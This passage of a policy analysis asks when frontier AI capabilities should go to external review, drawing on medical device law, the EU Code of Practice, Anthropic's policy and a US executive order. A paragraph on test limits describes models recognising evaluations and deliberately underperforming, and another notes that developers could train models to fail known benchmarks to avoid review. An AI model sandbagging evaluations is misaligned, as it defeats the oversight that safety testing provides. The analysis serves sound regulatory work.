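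Severity alone, though, is far too broad a criterion. FDA flagged a quarter of class II clearances as implantable or otherwise risky, but fewer than 1% of 510(k) devices later had a class I recall. A severity criterion for AI therefore needs a minimum level of harm, such as the casualty and damage figures in the Illinois law.

The total harm also depends on how long it continues. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model does $10 million of harm a month. If it runs only on the developer's computers, and the developer notices the harm and withdraws the model after three months, the total is $30 million. If the developer has published the model's weights (the parameter values that let anyone run a copy), people may keep using copies for five years, and the total is $600 million. The same capability could therefore justify external review in a model with published weights but not in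 one the developer can switch off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company under separate headings.

Most patients with a Sprint Fidelis lead had to keep it after the recall, which shows why irreversibility matters. But the case is also the best argument against giving this criterion much weight by itself, because a full review would probably have missed the fractures. A fault is no easier for reviewers to find when its harm would be hard to undo. Releasing a hosted model is also harder to reverse than it looks, because the developer can't take back instructions that a user has already copied, and a thief might steal the weights.

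Harm that takes years to appear can both strengthen and weaken the case for external review. It raises H, because more people are exposed before anyone notices. But it also narrows the gap between internal and external testers, because neither can see the harm before release. If internal testers would miss a slow fault 95% of the time and external testers 90% of the time, external review removes only about a twentieth of the expected harm. Early detection was more feasible with the ASR hip than with the Fidelis, because metal in patients' blood was a possible early sign. Slow harm should count in favour of external review when a reviewer can test for such a sign. For instance, a reviewer can check model-written code for hidden flaws long before anyone exploits them. Where there is no early sign, the money would do more good if spent on follow-up after release.

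### Novelty

Novelty makes q hard to estimate. It also raises m_int, because the developer has no established test to run. The class III default for new types of device reflects the same concern. The history of prolapse mesh and Rogers's tentative finding about young device types give it some support.

Nearly every frontier model is new in some respect, so a loose novelty criterion would send nearly all of them to review. The limits on device exemptions, which concern purpose, users and fundamental technology, suggest a tighter definition. A model might count as novel if it had an ability that earlier models lacked, had a new kind of access (such as control of laboratory equipment) or was released to a much wider group of users, but a higher version number alone wouldn't be enough.

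External testers have no experience with a new capability either, so m_ext may be high as well. That is a reason to let the novelty criterion lapse once people have learned how to test for the capability, much as the FDA can move a new type of device out of class III.

### Who audits in other industries

The remaining criteria concern how likely the developer is to miss a danger that someone else would find. Other industries have had to decide when to trust a company's own checks. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of their auditing systems, almost all American, including those for aircraft certification, radio devices, company accounts, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the approval of medical software.

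Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For aircraft, public bodies take part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. The study found that public bodies do more of the auditing in industries that score high on *criticality*, which covers potential harm to third parties, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies also do more where a few firms dominate the market, partly because there are fewer audits to do.

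From this they derive a three-step procedure for AI. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it. The second is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers. They think a company can safely choose its own auditor only when the risk is well understood and the test is standard, which is close to the reasoning behind device class II.

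Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a developer's management and security, and run standard benchmarks. They estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this if the risks stay high and uncertain.

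The study describes who audits what, but its authors state that they did not measure how well the systems work or what caused them. A regulator who copied the pattern could therefore copy old mistakes. Some of the scores are also rough. The study measured uncertainty about risk by the length of an industry's technical standards and the share still in development. Accounting, with about 100 pages of relevant standards, and radio devices, with about 5,000, were both scored as having low uncertainty.

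| Industry | Average score (1 = low, 3 = high) |
|---|---|
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Finance | 1.5 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

The range for AI runs from slightly above finance to above every industry in the study, so the scores don't determine how AI should be treated. They are also averages of up to seven factors, one of which is the amount of news coverage. In an average, a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another, but the decision rule multiplies its terms. If external testers would find nothing the developer missed, review has no value under the rule, no matter how severe the harm or how worried the public is.

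### Who should develop the test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, builds on this study but addresses who should develop an evaluation, not who should run it. Development includes writing the questions, building the tools and deciding how to score the answers. The distinction matters because whoever designs a test decides what counts as success, as Epic did.

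They describe four arrangements for developing a test. A government AI safety institute can develop it alone or with contracted experts, a government or company can fund third parties to develop it, or the AI company can develop it itself. They say there are nine criteria for choosing among these arrangements but number only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how important it is that the test's developer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, the technical skill involved, and how easily others can verify that it works.

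In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first identify the organisations capable of developing the test, then choose the most suitable of these by considering speed and independence. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could tell if the organisation's test didn't work, and how long that would take.

Their worked examples show that the same risk can call for different arrangements:

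| What the evaluation tests | Method | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Extensive access to the model | A government body |
| Help with biological weapons from unclassified information | Comparing people who have the model with people who don't | Funded third parties, perhaps with some tests required of AI companies |
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on the model from outside | Funded third parties, perhaps with some tests required of AI companies |

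The memo assigns the first job to government bodies because the work may involve classified information. In the other two cases, it allows tests from AI companies if others can verify them.

These answers don't apply directly to external review, because a developer might be the best party to write a test but a poor choice to judge the result. According to the memo, the two roles are hard to separate, since interpreting a result may require knowing a lot about how the test was developed. The memo's reasons still apply, however, and three of them become criteria for review.

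### Conflict of interest

All developers have an interest in finding their models safe, but this conflict of interest is stronger for some capabilities than for others, so its strength can help determine which ones need external review. Customers soon notice if a model is bad at spreadsheets, which gives the developer a good reason to find the fault first. But they won't complain that a model is too good at virology, and the developer may lose sales by restricting it.

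The history of medical products supports this criterion, though not because makers are usually dishonest. Olympus broke the law, but Epic got its flattering result honestly.

External reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's own assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about the use of the model, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

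The reviewer found real errors that didn't change the verdict. This suggests that external testers catch some things internal ones miss, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a dangerous model, because by METR's account this one wasn't dangerous.

Reviewers have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a third party that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to give them favourable results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer in that position may be cautious without being asked. The more a reviewer depends on the developer, the closer m_ext is likely to be to m_int.

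### How easily others can check the results

Internal evaluation may be enough if anyone can repeat a developer's test, because others will soon find a false or careless result. A competitor or a hospital can check an electronic thermometer against an accurate one in an afternoon. Epic's proprietary sepsis model was harder for outsiders to check.

A result that others can repeat may still be misleading. Another laboratory might well have reproduced DePuy's simulator tests of its hip implant, but that would not have made the tests any better at predicting how the implant would wear inside a patient. The criterion should therefore cover whether outsiders can confirm that the test predicts harm, as well as whether they can reproduce the score.

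The automation of AI research is among the hardest things for a regulator to check, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help competitors move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

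A result that the public can't check seems a strong case for external review, but the reviewer may not be able to interpret it either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. Access to the evidence still made some difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

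### Secret or rare expertise

A developer can't test properly for a danger it doesn't understand. Government weapons specialists may know which step usually stops amateurs from making a pathogen but be unable to tell an AI company. In that case, m_int is high, m_ext is much lower, and the developer can't close the gap through effort or honesty.

We can't really test the secrecy half of this criterion against medical devices, because reviewing a hip implant doesn't depend on classified information. But devices do show the value of outside specialists. FDA's advisory panel raised the question of metal particles nine years before the worldwide recall of the ASR hip.

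This criterion is easy to apply too widely. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk can use harmless questions, such as ones about troubleshooting laboratory methods. Few people are skilled at developing such tests, and any who spend a month on a minor capability are unavailable for a serious one. Rare expertise therefore raises C as well as widening the gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements, and announces work with SecureBio and Accenture as well as employee-like access for METR.

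### What current rules select

The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, names four risks that its signatories must assess in any model that poses systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers

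Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test for these risks. They are exempt from external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption is practical, but it allows internal evaluation where expertise is rarest. By the reasoning above, scarce expertise is a reason for a public body to supply the reviewer.

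Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, selects much less for external review. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. External review of a report is mandatory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also helps choose the company's board, asks for it. The only other case is a report on a "highly capable" model from which Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk from the public version.

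A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automating research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

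The redaction condition is a sensible use of checkability, because readers who can see the evidence need a reviewer less. The other condition is too narrow. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but crossing any of them doesn't make external review mandatory. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats and adds that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

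Anthropic also decides whether each condition is met, except that the Trust can ask for a review or declare a report significantly redacted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has gone beyond its own rule in practice, with METR reviewing parts of the February and August reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to require testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

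Recent events show how hard the "highly capable" condition is to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, based on what it expected of future models. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it believed, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the review condition applies to a report that covers a model over the threshold, so it is unclear whether the decision disclosed in the prospectus makes the next review mandatory.

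Anthropic had said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. One remedy is to require external review as soon as a developer can no longer confidently rule out a capability, much as new types of device default to class III.

### Applying the criteria to five capabilities

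The ratings in this table are judgements, and several could change with better evidence.

| | Biological weapons help | Offensive cyber ability | Automation of AI research | Manipulation | Spreadsheet skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and harm to outsiders | Very high | High | Possibly very high, but indirect | Unclear | Low |
| Irreversible | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Partly | No |
| Slow to show | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
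| Novelty | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
| Conflict of interest | High | High | Very high | High | Low |
| Others can check the results | With difficulty | Mostly | Hardly | With difficulty | Yes |
| Secret or rare expertise | Both | Some | Company secrets | Rare | No |
| Named in the EU Code | Yes | Yes | Partly, under loss of control | Yes | No |
| Can make review mandatory at Anthropic without the Trust | No | No | Yes | No | No |
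| Suggested route | External review | External review | External review | Internal evaluation for now | Internal evaluation |

Help with biological weapons is the clearest case for external review, because the harm is extreme and government specialists may know things the developer doesn't. Strangely, this capability can't trigger Anthropic's mandatory review.

Whether to require review of offensive cyber ability is harder to decide. Outsiders can check many of the results, so the gap between internal and external testers may be modest. Delay also hurts defenders, who use the same skill to find and fix flaws. But most victims of a cyberattack have no dealings with the developer, and a large attack could do enough damage to justify review even if the gap is small. The review could be fairly quick if the developer hands over its tests and the reviewer adds some of its own.

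Automating AI research would cause harm mostly through other capabilities. According to Anthropic's policy, faster research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The conflict of interest is unusually strong because the developer gains at least as much from this ability as any customer. The reviewer needs access to the company's internal data, and may need it well before any public release because the developer will use the model first.

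The suggestion for manipulation departs from the EU Code because of the gap. Suppose that q is 10% and H is $10 billion, both invented figures. If reviewers have no better test than the developer and the gap is one percentage point, external review would prevent $10 million of harm, which wouldn't cover a cost of $20 million. With a good test and a gap of ten points, it would prevent $100 million.

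Device law would favor external review of manipulation, since it puts risky device types that regulators don't know how to control in class III. But the maker of a class III device can usually run a clinical study with meaningful results, while a study of manipulation would need a measure of harm that reviewers trust. A government could fund outside researchers to develop that measure, as the Oxford memo suggests for other risks, and require external review once it works.

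The spreadsheet skill meets none of the criteria, so the developer can evaluate it internally, even when the same model's knowledge of biology needs external review. The reviewer would examine only that knowledge.

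## Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold

If a rule requires external review of models that are skilled at cyberattacks, someone has to measure that skill first. The developer often does this, because it has the model first. FDA can put a heart valve in class III based on its intended use, but nobody can tell from a description how well a new model attacks computer networks. A rule with a capability threshold therefore has to state what task the model must perform, which tests count, how hard the testers must try, how much margin to leave for error, who decides, and what happens when the results are unclear.

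### Turning a threshold into a task

"Gives substantial help with cyberattacks" is a poor threshold because two honest testers could disagree about what is substantial. An observable threshold might be that the model breaks into at least three of ten simulated company networks it has never seen, working alone for 24 hours with ordinary hacking tools (these figures are invented). Testers can count the break-ins, though they may still disagree about how closely a simulated network resembles a real one.

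Tests differ in how long they take and how closely they resemble real misuse. A set of written questions takes an afternoon but mostly measures knowledge. Hands-on tasks, such as those on simulated networks, are closer to misuse. A trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't is closer still, but it can take months. It makes sense to start with the quick tests and continue only if the model does well enough to cause concern, much as FDA asks for bench tests before clinical studies.

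Each of these tests is a proxy for what a model can do in real use. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a model answering 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. But real attackers don't draw their problems from that set, and they may find an approach that no tester thought of.

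The result also depends on *elicitation*, which is how hard testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They can give the model better tools, let it try many times, or train it further on the task. They can also test a version without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, they may mistake a refusal for an inability, and a user who later gets around the refusals will have a more capable model than the testers concluded.

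### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A test result shows the minimum a model can do. If a model breaks into a network during a test, later failures don't change the finding that it can break into that network. Failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model different *scaffolding*, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Scores on newer models still vary with the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow.

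A model that fails every test could still succeed for an attacker who uses the same method and tries enough times. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker who made 100 attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for cyberattacks, where attackers often lose little by failing and can see at once whether an attempt worked. Testers could reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts, but that wouldn't show what the model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

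Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse by people, though, they accept that testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, which outsiders can't use as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. They may well outperform an amateur, but a hostile government with its own specialists is harder to beat. Once the developer publishes the weights, any attacker can retrain the model too.

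If the worry is that the model itself will act against its developer, the testers have to be better than the model at finding its abilities, which is much harder. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers report that some recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Such a model may behave no differently during a test, but testers can no longer assume this, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Extra training on the task can bring out some hidden abilities, but only where people have examples of success to train on, and they have none for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet.

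### Where to set the cut-off

Test scores can understate what a model can do, so a cautious rule requires review at a score below the level that would be dangerous. The gap between these two scores is the safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to reviewers.

Suppose developers test 100 models, and 10 of them truly cross the threshold. The test gives each model a score from 0 to 100. The figures in this table are invented.

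| | Refer at 60 or above | Refer at 40 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models referred | 6 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless models referred needlessly | 5 | 27 |
| Harmless models left to internal evaluation | 85 | 63 |
| Total referred | 11 | 36 |
| Share of referred models that are dangerous | 55% | 25% |

Overall accuracy is a bad way to choose between these cut-offs. The higher one sorts 91 of the 100 models correctly and the lower one 72. A rule that never referred any model would sort 90 correctly, because most of the models are harmless.

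It is better to compare the cost of the lower cut-off with the harm it prevents. The lower cut-off sends 25 more models to review, three of them dangerous. At $20 million a review, the invented cost used earlier for a pathogen, these reviews would cost $500 million. If reviewers recognise only half the dangerous models they see, the lower cut-off is worthwhile when an unnoticed dangerous model would do more than about $333 million of harm on average. A regulator should clearly use the lower cut-off for help with a pathogen, where the invented expected harm is $50 billion. For an ability that might do $50 million of harm, the higher cut-off would be better.

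Weak elicitation can use up the whole margin. If the testers' methods take 20 points off every score, a model that should score 60 will score 40. A regulator who refers models at 40 would then miss four of the ten dangerous ones, while believing the margin had reduced the number to one. The GPT-4 Turbo results differed by 66 percentage points at the first attempt, more than any practical margin would have covered. A rule therefore needs a minimum standard of elicitation as well as a cut-off. The rule could list the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of expert work that a test must include, and require the developer to keep full records of the attempts.

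A regulator could check the standard by retesting a random sample of the models that were not referred. With the lower cut-off, 64 models are not referred and one of them is dangerous, so a sample of ten would include it only 16% of the time. The ten results would still help show whether developers' scores are systematically too low.

The margin also has to allow for capability gains after a test, since better scaffolding can make even a released model more capable without any change to the model itself. Some developers have tried to get earlier warning by testing for an easier skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable, because a model may acquire both skills between one scheduled test and the next.

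### Executive Order 14409

Since the summer of 2026, the US government has had a threshold of this kind for cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity, and the White House prepared an order on AI and security. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May with about three hours' notice. A former adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly warned President Trump that voluntary review could become licensing. The leaked draft had a 90-day window before release, which the order Trump signed on 2 June shortened to at most 30 days.

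Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, concerns cyber defence. Agencies must secure their own systems, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws. Prosecutors must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3, on new models, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. Read literally, that phrase could mean only the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier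 AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include deciding whether each model meets the threshold.

Developers don't have to take part. Those that do can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners. In the text, the partners get the model after this period and before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

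The order also says nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. It doesn't say what the government should do if it finds a model dangerous, and it gives developers no way to appeal against a designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

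How voluntary the scheme is in practice is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly in July after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company can't easily refuse a government request after seeing a competitor's models removed. It says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide such cases in secret and without explicit authority from Congress.

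The legal publication Just Security argued that a mandatory permit scheme would need statutory backing, which the order doesn't claim, and that the courts would quickly block a scheme without it. That is a good reason to think the order itself can't become such a scheme. The need for a statute gives developers less protection against other kinds of government pressure. For example, the government used export controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to its limited launch without any legal order.

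### What is public about the framework

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

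Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to reporters. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", without clearly defining either term. During the government's review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

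The reported exclusion of open models is hard to justify on risk alone, since a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The government may have had other reasons, such as being unable to review models developed abroad, but it hasn't published any.

Attempts to get the document have failed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that almost everything of substance was blacked out.

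On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 of the records it had found in response to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The accompanying index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), does reveal a little:

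- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

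The dates of those messages show that officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The index doesn't list the developers or models involved.

The government gives national security as one of its reasons for withholding the framework. But in August a White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily broadcast material just because it was unclassified, which suggested that the framework wasn't formally classified. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

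### Secrecy and the role of the NSA

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed tests of offensive skill could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to do badly on them to avoid review. And the NSA may know of attack methods that it can't describe to a private company, and a public benchmark would have to leave these out.

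These reasons don't extend to the whole process. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A small developer that wasn't invited to the White House can't tell whether its next model is likely to be covered, and customers and researchers can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried in May that a hidden benchmark would let officials favor some over others when choosing who got early access, although they thought the risk worth taking. Outsiders have no evidence that this has happened, but they have no way to find out.

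Even the government's other test results have become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review them. With the invented threshold of three networks out of ten, for example, a regulator could publish the task, the time limit and the number of break-ins that triggers review, while keeping the ten networks secret. Developers could then build similar networks and run their own tests, and attackers would learn little of use.

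The Federation of American Scientists raises a separate objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process could notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before government officials make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

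FDA also writes the requirements for devices and decides whether each product meets them, so combining the two roles doesn't by itself make a system unsound. But FDA publishes its classifications and special controls, and outside panels advise it in public. The NSA's benchmark has no comparable outside check. The proposed research centres would provide part of one, but they work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. It would help to add a few cleared experts from outside the department who are allowed to publish a general opinion on whether the benchmark is sound.

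### The default when evidence is unclear

In the screening example, 25 of the 100 models score between 40 and 60. Three of them are dangerous and 22 are harmless, but the test can't distinguish the two groups. The rule's default determines what happens to these models.

US device law puts new types of device in class III, the strictest class, by default. When a model is untested or it is unclear whether it has crossed the threshold, most AI rules leave its review to the developer.

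| Rule | What happens while the danger is unknown |
|---|---|
| US device law, for a new type of device | The device is in class III, and the maker must satisfy FDA before selling it |
| EU AI Act, for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the provider must evaluate the model but may release it |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may ask the government whether the model is covered, or may release it without asking |
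| Anthropic's policy, for automating AI research | The threshold doesn't make external review mandatory until Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it |

The default also affects how well developers test. If a model needs review only when a test result triggers it, a developer that tests badly gets a low score and an easier release. If a model goes to review unless the developer can show that it falls well short of the threshold, bad testing leads to more scrutiny, so the developer has a reason to elicit the model's full capabilities. This is probably the most useful lesson AI rules could take from the device default, because regulators will never be able to watch every test.

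Copying the default exactly would be a mistake, because nearly every frontier model is new in some way and harmless ones would fill the reviewers' time. Device law had the same problem on a smaller scale, and Congress created De Novo classification to move low-risk devices out of class III. Reviewers may also have little time, since the order's window is only 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the 90 days in the draft, doubt whether the government's testing centre could have kept up during a recent three-month period when developers released six models.

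A narrower default would apply to one dangerous capability at a time, and only to models above a low computing threshold or with strong results on public benchmarks. If a model scored below 40 in a test that met the elicitation standard, the developer could rely on its own evaluation. A model that scored 60 or more would go to full external review. If the score fell between those, or the developer hadn't tested properly, an outside tester would spend a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, trying to push the model over the capability threshold. The model would go to full review if the tester succeeded, and the developer could release it if a serious attempt failed.

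On the invented figures, this would require 25 short examinations and between 11 and 14 full reviews, depending on how many of the three dangerous models in the middle group the outside tester caught. Sending the whole middle group to full review would require 36 full reviews. Starting with short examinations would still miss the one dangerous model that scores below 40, and any in the middle group whose abilities the outside tester also failed to elicit. A regulator might reasonably send the middle group straight to full review for a capability as dangerous as help with a pathogen. The short examination is probably the better default for cyber skills, because each week of delay does defenders some harm.

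## Deciding when a new model may rely on an earlier model's review

A full external review can take weeks, and a developer may release another version of its model before the review ends. Most new versions differ little from the last one, so reviewing each from scratch would waste reviewers' time. A routing rule therefore has to state when a developer may rely on the review of an earlier model. FDA answers a similar question thousands of times a year when it decides whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. The EU and Anthropic have each written an answer for AI.

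### The EU exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues exempt a model from the Code's usual external testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, such as cyber offence. The developer first chooses a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

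- The reference went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about the reference's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think the reference's risks are unacceptable.

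The developer then compares the new model with the reference, and three more conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", meaning quick standard tests. The developer may ignore a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
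- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The exemption is best used for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. If the smaller model scores lower on every test and has the same safeguards, a second round of external testing would probably find nothing new.

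A model that qualifies needs no external testing for that risk before release, and the developer need not give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also need not publish a summary of its report or make the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models. The developer must still assess the risks itself, send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison, and report serious incidents. The AI Office doesn't have to agree with the comparison before the model goes on sale.

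Many updates don't need the exemption. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model. If further training or a new tool materially weakens the case that the model is safe, the developer must repeat its risk assessment before releasing the change. But the developer decides whether a change is material, as Olympus did with its duodenoscope.

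### Anthropic's "significantly more capable" trigger

Anthropic also compares new models with old ones, but it uses the result to decide when to publish a new risk analysis, not when to seek independent review. Between its regular risk reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define "significantly". For models used only internally, Anthropic compares levels of risk and has 30 days to publish.

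The May 2025 version of the policy was more exact. Anthropic then counted a model as "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment if its test performance corresponded to a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. A model also counted once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it had no good way to measure those improvements.

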